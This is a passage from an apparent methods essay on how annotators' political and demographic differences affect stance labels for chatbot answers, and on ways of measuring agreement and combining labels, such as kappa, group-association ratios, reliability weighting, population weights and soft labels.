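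The chatbot's overall score changes only if the first pair is less strict with hedges about left-leaning statements than about right-leaning ones. Suppose the chatbot gives the same mix of answers to left-leaning statements, and both pairs label those hedges "neutral". Faulborn and colleagues' formula then scores the chatbot −0.15 with the first pair's labels and 0 with the second pair's. Two people with the same politics could easily share a habit of treating a hedge as a refusal only when the statement is right-wing.

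A team with one annotator from each pair would report a kappa of 0.55. A reviewer might well prefer a team with a kappa of 1.0, but only the mixed team would have discovered that its codebook needs a rule for hedges.

### Four possible outcomes

The scheme by van der Velden and colleagues combines two questions: whether a text has one correct label, and whether the annotators agree.

| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
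|---|---|---|
| The text has one correct label | Valid agreement | Measurement error or bias |
| The text supports several readings | Annotator sample bias | Valid disagreement |

When a text supports several readings, annotators may all choose the same one because they have similar backgrounds. Kappa can't distinguish this *annotator sample bias* from valid agreement, because the annotators agree in both cases. Researchers who offer a high kappa as proof of quality therefore assume that the agreement is valid.

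Annotators can also agree on a wrong label for a text that has a right one. In Törnberg's study of senators' tweets, for example, the experts, the crowd workers and GPT-4 all guessed "Democrat" too often. Van der Velden and colleagues count agreement on a wrong label as error or bias, because they define that category to include disagreement with the correct label as well as disagreement among annotators. A high kappa is therefore compatible with three of the four outcomes.

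The scheme classifies problems but doesn't show how common each one is. Van der Velden and colleagues did not test all four outcomes, and their experiment found no overall effect of ideological distance. They also point out that if annotators were a large random sample of the population, ignoring their personal differences would merely add noise, but a gold standard often comes from a handful of experts who study or work at universities.

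### Disagreement that comes from the text

The idea of valid disagreement comes from Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*. They trace such disagreement to texts with more than one possible meaning.

Some of these texts are underspecified. During the 2020 campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?", which an annotator could read as a prediction or an expression of doubt. Other texts have several meanings. Palestinian protesters held a sign reading "We cannot breathe since 1948", echoing the last words of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. The sign clearly criticises Israel, but annotators could disagree about whether it also criticises the United States or denies Israel's right to exist.

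Baden and colleagues also include cases where the meaning is clear but the codebook allows two ways to record it. When the politician Stacey Abrams predicted that Trump would "likely not win", annotators could record a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. This is more a gap in the codebook than a property of the text, and the researchers added rules for such cases.

They propose a way to tell valid disagreement from an annotator's bias. Valid disagreement comes from the text itself, so the same texts should divide any group of annotators, whereas a biased annotator leans the same way on text after text. The two can be hard to separate, as the 30 hedged answers show. All the disputed labels are on these answers, but which label each one gets depends on the pair of annotators. Annotators can interpret an unclear text differently, and their backgrounds may determine which interpretation they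 choose. If everyone on the panel interprets it the same way, there is no disagreement to analyse.

Researchers can usually force agreement by making the codebook stricter, but Baden and colleagues warn that this may make the labels less valid. In a study of online comments about conspiracy theories, only a tiny fraction referred to one unambiguously. Researchers could tell annotators to read like someone who suspects conspiracies everywhere, or like a mainstream reader who notices only blunt references. Either instruction could raise agreement, but the two would produce very different counts.

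This problem may affect stance less than other variables. Baden and colleagues list stance among the easier variables to measure, because texts usually contain many redundant signs of it. That is plausible for a newspaper editorial, but a two-sentence chatbot answer has fewer such signs.

They also suggest subtracting valid disagreement from the observed disagreement before calculating reliability. This seems risky, because a badly worded codebook will also produce disagreement over the same texts every time. Consistent disagreement therefore doesn't prove that both readings are defensible. Their other suggestion, reading the disputed texts to see whether each label makes sense, is safer.

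### The same guidelines with different teams

Agreement can depend on who the annotators are, not only on the texts and the codebook. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) found that agreement was much higher in some teams than in others. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, someone who refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because she wants to have babies leaves out the premise that vaccines cause infertility. Five annotators labelled 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration as having an unstated premise, an unstated conclusion or neither.

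All five annotators labelled one set of 186 tweets, and teams of three labelled seven other batches of about 185 tweets each, using the same guidelines.

| Team | Krippendorff's alpha for each batch | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1, 2 and 3 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators 2, 3 and 4 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Annotators 3, 4 and 5 | 0.22, 0.28 | 0.25 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the variation in agreement mainly to who was on each team. This is probably right, but the tweets also differed between batches, and alpha for annotators 2, 3 and 4 ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 although the team never changed. The set that all five annotators labelled is better evidence because everyone read the same tweets. Alpha for all five was 0.37. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 agreed well with each other, with a highest pairwise kappa of 0.80, while annotators 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest.

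The paper lists the annotators' nationalities, age range and academic fields but not their politics, so the study shows that the choice of annotators matters but not which of their traits was responsible.

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of one person changing the result. Three annotators judged whether news passages and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness. In the second round of labelling, their overall agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, was 0.62. In the third round, a new annotator replaced one of the three, and the AC1 fell to 0.22.

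The new annotator marked 66.7% of the 150 texts as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. The new annotator and the one who marked the fewest texts disagreed on 67, and the published percentages imply that the new annotator chose "stigma" on 65 of those. The new annotator also marked nearly all the texts that the other considered stigmatising. The two seem to have had a similar idea of stigma but very different thresholds for it.

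The new annotator is a much more likely cause of the lower agreement in the third round than the new decision rule or the new texts, because the AC1 between the two returning annotators barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.49. The newcomer, a psychology PhD student specialising in stigma, replaced a psychology professor with expertise in the same subject, so even people with similar training can have very different thresholds.

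Baes and colleagues settled the disagreements through discussion. They labelled 87 of the 470 texts in their finished benchmark as stigmatising, fewer than the newcomer alone had marked among 150. The team must therefore have overruled some of the newcomer's positive labels or dropped those texts.

### Comparing agreement within and between groups

A single agreement figure for a mixed panel can hide a split between groups. If all four annotators in the hedging example formed one panel, their Fleiss' kappa would be 0.67 whether each hedge split them into the original pairs or into two random pairs. To tell these situations apart, researchers have to compare agreement within groups with agreement between them.

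Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide one by the other:

Group association = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and everyone else

They measure agreement within the group with Krippendorff's alpha, then divide it by agreement with outsiders, measured with a version of alpha that only compares people from different groups. A ratio of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. Above 1, members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and below 1 the opposite is true. In the hedging example the ratio is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. With random splits it would be about 1.

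Interpreting the ratio requires the figures for agreement both within and between groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) applied the same measures to safety ratings and found low agreement between demographic groups, but that result means little without the figures for agreement within each group. The ratio can also look extreme when both figures are close to zero.

A *permutation test* checks whether chance could explain the ratio. The researchers shuffle the group memberships among the annotators thousands of times and recalculate the ratio each time. They keep each annotator's labels together because those labels are not independent. If few shuffles produce a ratio as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

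This test needs more people than most stance panels have. There are only three ways to divide four annotators into two pairs, so even the clearest split would arise by chance one time in three. Two groups of three allow ten divisions, and two groups of four allow 35. If the test treats the two groups alike, each group needs at least four members before a result can reach the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a moderate difference would take many more annotators.

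*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) describes another comparison, which calculates alpha between the groups' most common labels for each text. This is useful when researchers plan to use majority votes, since it measures how far the groups' final labels would differ.

### Similar people who disagree

Annotators with the same politics do not always agree with each other more than a mixed group does. In Shen and Rosé's study of Reddit posts, alpha was lower among right-leaning annotators and among centrists than across the whole panel. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) provides only indirect evidence, because it compared individual annotators' labels with the combined label for each text, not with the labels of others who shared their politics. Average agreement was 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals,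 and the differences were not statistically significant.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found the same complication with race and gender. In one of their datasets, 104 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
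| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed more with each other than with other people, largely because they strongly preferred the label "safe" to "unsafe". Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with other Asian women. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such groups contain subgroups whose members agree more with outsiders. Each of the two groups had only nine people, and only the White men's result remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. These were safety labels, so the figures may not carry over to political stance.

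Low agreement within a political group doesn't rule out a shared leaning either. Suppose two Republicans each label 45% of a chatbot's answers "disagree", but often pick different answers, while Democrats label only 35% that way. The two Republicans' kappa would be low, but both sets of their labels would make the chatbot look more opposed to the statements than the Democrats' labels would.

Researchers should therefore also compare which way each group's labels lean. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* estimated each annotator's error rates and then tested whether demographic group predicted them. Stance researchers who lack correct labels can't measure errors, but they can calculate each annotator's share of "agree" labels minus their share of "disagree" labels, separately for left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and compare the groups' averages.

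### Adding an outsider

Most existing panels have too few people to compare groups. An easier check is to have an outsider label a random sample of the texts. The outsider should differ from the panel in the trait that worries the researchers, usually politics, and should have read the codebook but not taken part in the team's discussions. If the team has trained the outsider on difficult cases, the outsider may have learned the team's habits.

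The direction of the disagreements matters more than kappa here. If the outsider and the panel were equally likely to err in either direction, six disputed labels would all lean the same way about 3% of the time. In the hedging example, an outsider who reads hedges as neutral would disagree with the first pair on about 30% of the texts, always in the same direction, so a few dozen texts would be enough to expose the problem, though a weaker leaning would take a larger sample to detect.

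An outsider's disagreement with the panel doesn't show who is right. In the stigma study, the newcomer may have seen stigma where there was none, or the others may have missed it. If the outsider agrees with the panel, that is some reassurance, but all of them may still share a bias.

### Keeping the labels from before the discussion

Researchers should calculate agreement before the annotators talk to each other, because discussion can remove the evidence of a real difference. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) describes how two Kenyan annotators disagreed about the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, the ethnic groups then in power. When a passage set one of these groups against the rest of the population, one annotator labelled that group an ethnic minority and the other labelled it an indigenous group. After several discussions, they agreed on a new label, "large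 ethnic groups".

The new label was probably an improvement, so discussion is worthwhile. But agreement calculated only on the revised labels would not have shown that there was a dispute about who counts as a minority. It could also hide a disagreement between a left-wing and a right-wing annotator who discussed hedged answers until they settled on "neutral".

Seeing other people's labels can have a similar effect. In the enthymeme study, two more people reviewed each tweet after reading the original annotations, and they agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators had agreed among themselves. Pastor and Oostdijk did not take this as evidence that the majority was right, and they calculated agreement from the original labels only.

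### When low agreement is worse

One could object that a team whose annotators disagree is worse off than one whose annotators agree. Krippendorff writes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. Suppose every text has one correct label. If two annotators disagree on 30 of 100 texts, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 30, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85%. Perfect agreement removes that limit but doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both annotators could give the same wrong labels.

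The reply therefore holds when the label records literal wording or the author's meaning, and when researchers need one standard for comparing newspapers or chatbots. In these cases, clearer instructions can help. In the first practice round of the enthymeme study, alpha for whether anything was left unstated was only 0.02. It rose to 0.45 by the third round, after Pastor and Oostdijk required annotators to write out each argument and narrowed the definition of which unstated claims counted. Each round had only about 40 tweets, so the figures are rough, but clearly not all of the early disagreement was valid.

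The reply is weaker when only the overall balance of labels matters. Suppose "neutral" is the right label for all 30 hedges, and two careless annotators each label every hedge at random from the three options. On average, their kappa would be 0.66, and their share of "agree" labels minus their share of "disagree" labels would be +0.10, which is correct. The pair with a kappa of 1.0 that read every hedge as "disagree" would get −0.20, though the careless pair's labels would still be poor training data.

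Random mistakes won't always balance out so evenly. Baden and colleagues cite simulations by Geiß in which fairly low reliability was sometimes enough for large samples, but detecting subtle patterns in small samples required high agreement.

When the label records how readers understand a text, annotators who agree perfectly may still misrepresent how the public understands it. But researchers still have to rule out careless labelling, and they can't tell from a low kappa who was careless.

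In Pastor and Oostdijk's last practice round, alpha for the three annotators fell to 0.31, although two of them still had a kappa of 0.75. Each annotator had also written out the reasoning behind the labels, and these notes showed that one of the two who agreed had produced runs of off-topic answers. Pastor and Oostdijk left that annotator out of the main study, even though the third would have looked less reliable from the scores alone.

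## Combining the labels of a divided panel

A classifier usually learns from one label per text, so when annotators disagree, researchers must either merge the labels (usually called *aggregation*) or change what the classifier learns. Researchers have long seen disagreement as a quality problem, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that they often attribute it to confusing tasks or to inexperienced, uninformed or biased annotators. Perspectivist researchers instead regard some disagreement as information worth keeping.

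An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose 100 annotators, 70 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning, label a chatbot's hedged answer to a political statement. If 70% of the left-leaning annotators and 20% of the right-leaning ones choose "disagree", and everyone else chooses "neutral", the answer gets 55 "disagree" labels and 45 "neutral" labels.

### Discussion until one label remains

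Some teams discuss each item they labeled differently until they agree, as Faulborn and colleagues did for their test set. This assumes that a right answer exists and that people can find it by giving reasons, which is sensible when someone has missed a negation or misread the codebook.

Discussion can also teach annotators a common rule. When Thebault-Spieker and colleagues prepared their posts about politics, two members of the team labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on about 76% of it. They discussed the differences, then labelled another tenth and agreed on about 91%, with a kappa of 0.81. Those were new posts, so the two had probably learned to apply the same rule, not just settled individual cases. They then divided the remaining 80% between them, so only one person labelled each of those posts.

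The method fails when the outcome depends on which annotators take part. If three people are drawn at random from the example panel, all three will lean left about a third of the time, and at least two will 78% of the time. A lone right-leaning annotator might persuade the others, but might also give in to save time.

### Majority vote

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) defines majority voting as choosing the label that at least half of the annotators assigned, and lists manual tie-breaking as a supplement for texts without a majority. Stance datasets often need tie-breaking because three annotators can split evenly between "agree", "neutral" and "disagree".

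According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), majority voting can work quite well when most annotators are accurate and about equally so. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time.

The calculation does not hold when annotators lean the same way for the same reason. If five people were drawn from a large pool with the same mix as the example panel, a majority would label the hedged answer "disagree" 59% of the time. With 101 people, this would happen about 84% of the time. Adding annotators from the same pool makes the label more stable without making it correct.

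A bare majority also looks the same in the finished dataset as a unanimous vote. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) avoids this by requiring a 70% majority and giving all other texts a label for annotator disagreement. The hedged answer, with 55% for "disagree", would get that label. Stance researchers would then have to decide how to count such texts in the bias score.

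### Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset that uses the method, describes the steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from all the annotators' labels.
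2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with these estimates.
3. Estimate the most likely labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

A later method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, 2013), treats each label as either the true label or a guess and estimates how often each annotator guesses. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) reports that MACE's labels are usually more useful for training than majority votes and that its competence scores correlate strongly with annotators' actual proficiency.

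Both methods assume that each text has one correct label, and they rate annotators by how well they agree with others. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls Dawid and Skene's approach "a popularity contest for labels". The approach works well when the unpopular labels are mistakes, but it can't distinguish mistakes from labels given by a political minority.

### How a political minority comes to look careless

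Suppose a mostly left-leaning panel sorts chatbot answers into "disagree" and "neutral". Four-fifths of the answers are clear and the rest are hedged. Left-leaning annotators read the hedged answers as "disagree", while right-leaning ones read them as "neutral". Every annotator also mislabels 5% of the answers by accident. Because most annotators lean left, the software that combines the labels marks the hedged answers as "disagree".

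It therefore estimates that left-leaning annotators are 95% accurate. For right-leaning annotators, who are just as careful, the estimate is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

A left-leaning annotator who labeled every fifth text at random would get 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so a careless member of the majority looks more reliable than a careful member of the minority.

The estimates then change the labels. With two possible labels and independent errors, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy *a* is

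weight = log(a / (1 − a))

This gives left-leaning annotators a weight of 2.94 and right-leaning ones 1.21. If one left-leaning annotator labels a hedged answer "disagree" and two right-leaning annotators label it "neutral", an ordinary majority vote gives "neutral". The weighted vote gives "disagree", because 2.94 is more than 2 × 1.21. Reliability weighting therefore overrules the right-leaning minority on the panel even when they cast most of the votes on a text.

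Dawid and Skene's full method estimates separate error rates for each label, so it would discount the right-leaning annotators' "neutral" labels in particular. Luo and colleagues adapted MACE for their global warming labels by adding a bias term for each annotator, but their model still estimates what a typical worker would choose, which depends on who the workers are.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated the problem with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. They varied the share of items on which the two groups disagreed and the share of labels that annotators chose at random. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two similar methods remained accurate for the majority but became less accurate for the minority.

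MACE also became worse at estimating annotators' competence. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the simulated annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for Ivey and colleagues' own method, which takes group membership into account. The correlations were similar for both groups, but MACE could still have scored the minority unfairly, because lowering all of its members' scores by the same amount would not change the correlation within the group.

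Before weighting stance labels by annotator reliability, researchers should compare the average reliability score of each political group. If right-leaning annotators score lower overall but do equally well on clear texts, the cause is probably how they read the ambiguous ones.

### Weighting the panel to match a population

Survey researchers often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. The weight for each group is

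weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the panel

In the example, suppose the researchers want the left and the right to count equally.

| Annotators | Share of panel | Share choosing "disagree" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 70% | 70% | 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 |
| Right-leaning | 30% | 20% | 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67 |

The raw share of "disagree" labels is 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 55%. With equal groups and the same rate of "disagree" labels within each group, the share is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 45%, so the majority label changes from "disagree" to "neutral".

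The two labels tie when 60% of the population is left-leaning, and a higher or lower share determines which label wins. The researchers therefore have to justify their choice of population. The readers of a particular newspaper, for example, may well be more than 60% left-leaning.

Weighting assumes that the annotators from each group resemble the rest of that group in the population. It also reduces precision, so 100 annotators with these weights provide about as much information as 84 equally weighted ones. With only seven left-leaning and three right-leaning annotators, the weighted share would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 45% from 55%. Weighting is more useful for totals over many texts than for the label on any one text.

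*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the weights by copying labels. If two-thirds of the labels come from group A and one-third from group B, but the population is evenly divided, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the method uses each label from group A once and each from group B twice. In the 70–30 panel, the ratio of the weights is 2.33, which rounds to 2. Doubling the right-leaning labels gives a "disagree" share of 47%, close to the 45% that the exact weights give.

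A test on 3,000 tweets used simulated annotators, half of whom were more inclined to see offensive language. A classifier trained on an unbalanced panel gave probabilities further from the true share of "offensive" labels, and copying the underrepresented group's labels largely corrected this. The F1 scores hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only F1 would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not help on the full set of tweets but seemed to help on the most disputed ones.

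The test favoured the method, because group membership was the only systematic difference between the simulated annotators. In a real panel, weighting by age or education will do little if politics divides the labels. Copying also multiplies the quirks of the few people it copies, and it can't help if nobody from a group took part.

### Three remedies for political and gender differences

Political scientists have begun to propose these corrections for their own data. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues, *Journal of Politics*, published online December 2025) examined images from the United States and texts from the Netherlands. In both cases, labels differed significantly with annotators' gender and political identity on a range of tasks.

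They consider three remedies:

- adjusting labels according to the annotator's identity
- weighting the combined labels to match the demographics of a target population
- deliberately modelling the differences between subgroups

One possible adjustment is to subtract each group's usual leaning from its members' labels. This requires a neutral reference point, which is hard to define when every annotator has political views. In the example, adjusting the right-leaning annotators to match the left would make the share of "disagree" 70%, while adjusting the left-leaning annotators to match the right would make it 20%. Weighting makes the reference population explicit, and modelling subgroups removes the need for a single answer.

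The Dutch texts usefully add to the evidence from American panels, although a statistically significant difference may be small. Webb Williams and colleagues recommend collecting annotators' characteristics for every task. Without them, researchers can't apply any of the three remedies.

### Soft labels

A soft label stores the share of annotators who chose each category. The hedged answer would enter the training data as 55% "disagree" and 45% "neutral", or the reverse after weighting. During training, the classifier's loss on a text is

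loss = −(y₁ log p₁ + y₂ log p₂ + … + yₖ log pₖ)

Here *y* is the share of annotators who chose a label and *p* is the classifier's probability for it. With an ordinary label, one *y* is 1 and the rest are 0, so training pushes the probability of that label towards 1. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the shares of annotators who chose each label. Sirotkina points out that the change takes one line of code.

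Soft labels can make a bias score much less sensitive to small changes in the panel. Suppose 30 of 100 answers to right-leaning statements are hedged, and the panel divides on each as in the example. The table shows how much those 30 answers would contribute to the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement.

| Label for each hedged answer | Original panel | Weighted to equal groups |
|---|---|---|
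| Majority label | −0.30 | 0 |
| Soft label | −0.165 | −0.135 |

Weighting the groups equally changes the bias by 0.30 with majority labels and by 0.03 with soft labels. To keep this advantage, researchers have to calculate the score from the classifier's probabilities. If they convert each prediction to its most likely label, a 55% probability of "disagree" becomes "disagree" again.

This approach doesn't require a single correct answer, but it assumes that the annotators' disagreement is worth reproducing. If annotators picked a label at random a fifth of the time, a text that they would otherwise all label "agree" would get about 7% "neutral" labels and 7% "disagree" labels. Ivey and colleagues argue that methods which learn from every label probably give too much weight to such mistakes. Small panels are also a problem, because with three annotators a label's share can only be 0, one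 third, two thirds or 1.

Soft labels also don't show who disagreed. As Sirotkina notes, a text that divides Democrats from Republicans can have the same soft label as one that divides the young from the old. *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) adds that when annotators choose between only two labels, a soft label can represent at most two points of view on a text, however many groups took part.

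### A separate prediction for each group

To keep the groups separate, researchers can train a classifier with a shared language model and a separate output for each group, trained only on that group's labels. For the hedged answer, the classifier should then predict that 70% of left-leaning readers and 20% of right-leaning readers would choose "disagree". Researchers can report a bias score for each group or combine the two scores using any population weights they choose.

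Sirotkina built a classifier of this general kind for political images, training it on the roughly 82,000 ratings by 5,575 American adults described earlier. For each pair of groups, a separate model predicts from the image alone whether the two groups will rate it similarly or one will rate it substantially higher. The models do not predict the exact rating each group would give.

Its accuracy below is the median over ten runs for whichever of the two outcomes was harder to predict. Random guessing would score about 50%.

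| Groups compared | Image-only classifier | Extended classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 78.9% | Not needed |
| People with warmer feelings towards Democrats or Republicans | 78.5% | Not needed |
| Democrats and Republicans | 68.7% | Not needed |
| Younger and older people | 50% to 58% | 68.9% |
| Women and men | 50% to 58% | 62.0% |
| People with more and less education | 50% to 58% | 61.0% |

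All thirteen demographic comparisons fell between 50% and 58%. Sirotkina extended the classifier to learn from individual ratings and from several traits of each respondent at once, which improved the results for age, gender and education. Income still had no detectable effect. Among women, the image-only classifier predicted differences between Democrats and Republicans with 82.0% accuracy, so the political signal does not simply reflect the parties' different mixes of men and women.

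The software also set the cut-off above which a gap counted as a difference, using the value that best separated the two outcomes in the training images. It did not use the test images for this. The cut-off may differ between comparisons, so the figures for party and ideology are not strictly comparable.

The general design should carry over to stance texts, but the accuracy figures probably will not, because the ratings recorded people's own attitudes. Stance datasets also tend to have far fewer labels per item. In the global warming data, sentences had fewer than two Republican labels on average, far too few to estimate a Republican share for each sentence.

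Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, needs less data because it estimates a single label per group while screening out apparent guesses. In their simulation, five annotators per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of the panel, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%, because random selection often misses so small a group. Five randomly chosen annotators would include nobody from a 10% minority on 59% of the texts. Giving every text to members of each group, as recommended earlier, avoids much of this problem.

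On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels were better than the alternatives at predicting how groups rated politeness, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

### Does group membership help to predict labels?

A classifier with a separate output for each group is useful only if group membership helps predict the labels. Orlikowski and colleagues have twice found that it helps very little. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic classifier had a separate output for each annotator. They then added a layer for each group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared this model with one that assigned annotators to groups at random.

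The real groups did not improve the predictions significantly, and random groups worked just as well. For female annotators, for example, macro F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Women may label more texts as toxic on average, but that average is little help in predicting how a particular woman will label a text, especially when the classifier has already learned from her own labels.

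In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) reached nearly the opposite result with data from the same collection. They predicted individual ratings on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive) and measured the average error.

| Information besides the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Annotator's ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Answers to a survey about online content | 0.79 |
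| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that IDs did badly because a language model makes better use of descriptions in words than of arbitrary codes. But their descriptions were so detailed that fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator. The model could therefore have used most descriptions as IDs, learning about individual annotators when it appeared to be learning about groups.

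*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including offensiveness and sentiment. The language model Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on the texts together with annotators' age, gender, race and education. Adding these traits improved its predictions slightly, but adding an ID for each annotator improved them much more. The improvement from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. For annotators the model had never seen, neither demographics nor IDs made a noticeable difference.

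This is good evidence that age, gender, race and education are weak predictors of how a new person will label a text. It does not settle the question for stance, because neither study by Orlikowski and colleagues included the annotators' politics. Fleisig and colleagues included political stance, along with religion and other traits, but their table does not show its effect separately. Sirotkina's results suggest that politics may be far more informative than demographics, though for a different kind of judgement.

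The studies also don't address how Republicans as a whole read a chatbot's answers. If 20% of one group and 70% of another choose "disagree", the group averages matter for a bias score even when group membership poorly predicts any one person's answer. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), for example, predicted how much annotators would disagree about a text rather than what each would say, and its predictions were better with demographic information.

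Stance researchers can repeat the 2023 study's comparison on their own data by training one classifier with the annotators' real political groups and another with shuffled groups, then testing how well each predicts the groups' label shares on new texts. If the shuffled version does as well, the panel's labels provide no support for predicting each group separately.

### The risk of stereotyping

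Separate predictions for each group can exaggerate how alike its members are. In the example, a classifier that stored one label per group would record "disagree" for the left and "neutral" for the right, misrepresenting 30% of the left-leaning annotators and 20% of the right-leaning ones. NUTMEG has this weakness because it assumes everyone in a group would give the same label when paying attention. A moderate Republican who sides with the Democrats on hedged answers would look careless, much as right-leaning annotators did under ordinary reliability weighting.

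Predicting the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of a single label, reduces the problem, since "20% of right-leaning annotators chose 'disagree'" includes the minority within the group. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) suggest that learning from individuals' labels could preserve this variety better than describing people only by their traits.

Another option is to group annotators by how they label. Vitsakis and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's labels without using personal details, grouped similar labelling patterns, and only then checked who was in each group. They tried this on the global warming sentences of Luo and colleagues and on a media bias dataset.

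In the media bias data, the best model found 19 groups of annotators who labelled similarly. Seven had a political make-up clearly different from that of the whole dataset. The other 12 did not, so annotators with different politics often labelled alike. Grouping annotators by how they label avoids assuming that Republicans think alike, but the groups are harder to interpret than political ones, and researchers can't use them for population weights because their sizes in the population are unknown.

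### Matching the method to the label

The best method depends mainly on what the codebook says a label should record.

| What the label records | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The literal wording | Discussion in a small team, or majority vote or reliability weighting in a crowd | Whether the disputed texts point to a gap in the codebook |
| The author's meaning | Discussion, with people who know the source and have different politics | Whether the minority knows something that the majority missed |
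| How the public reads the text | Soft labels weighted to that public | Whether each group has enough annotators |
| How particular groups read it | Predicted label shares for each group | Whether real groups predict better than shuffled ones |

Reliability weighting is risky when the labels are meant to record what the author meant, because a post can contain a joke that only people on the author's side recognise. If three liberals miss a conservative joke and one conservative understands it, the software will count the only correct annotator as wrong.

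Sirotkina similarly distinguishes factual tasks, for which one combined label is appropriate, from evaluative tasks, for which the distribution of labels is the result. Using a single label for an evaluative task favours whichever group dominates the panel, while modelling groups separately in a factual task may make ordinary mistakes look like differences of perspective. Stance labelling can be either kind of task, sometimes within one dataset, because "I oppose this law" requires little evaluation and a hedged paragraph about the same law requires a lot.

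Researchers who keep the individual labels can switch to another method of combining them later. The plausibility dataset with the 70% rule includes the raw ratings, the share for each label and the MACE labels alongside the majority labels. If a stance dataset were published in the same way, readers could recalculate a chatbot's bias score by each method and check whether its lean to the left or right stays the same.

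## Training, testing and reporting the classifier

Researchers usually divide one collection of labelled texts at random into a training set and a test set, so the same annotators have labelled both. If they all read hedged answers as "disagree", the classifier learns to do the same and is scored as correct when it does so on the test set. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) point out in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* that a flawed sample divided this way can produce a high F1 score even if the labels are not valid.

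*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses this common design. Three researchers labelled about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts on the Israel–Palestine conflict, choosing from seven labels such as "biased against Israel" and "unclear". The kappa between them was 0.65 to 0.68, and they settled disagreements by discussion. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 70% of the texts reached a macro F1 of 0.774 on the 20% reserved for testing. A GPT model given no labelled examples had a kappa of only 0.338 with the human labels.

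GPT may simply have been worse at the task, or RoBERTa may have learned the labelling conventions of three particular people. The test set can't show which explanation is right, because its labels follow the same conventions.

### How imperfect labels distort the score

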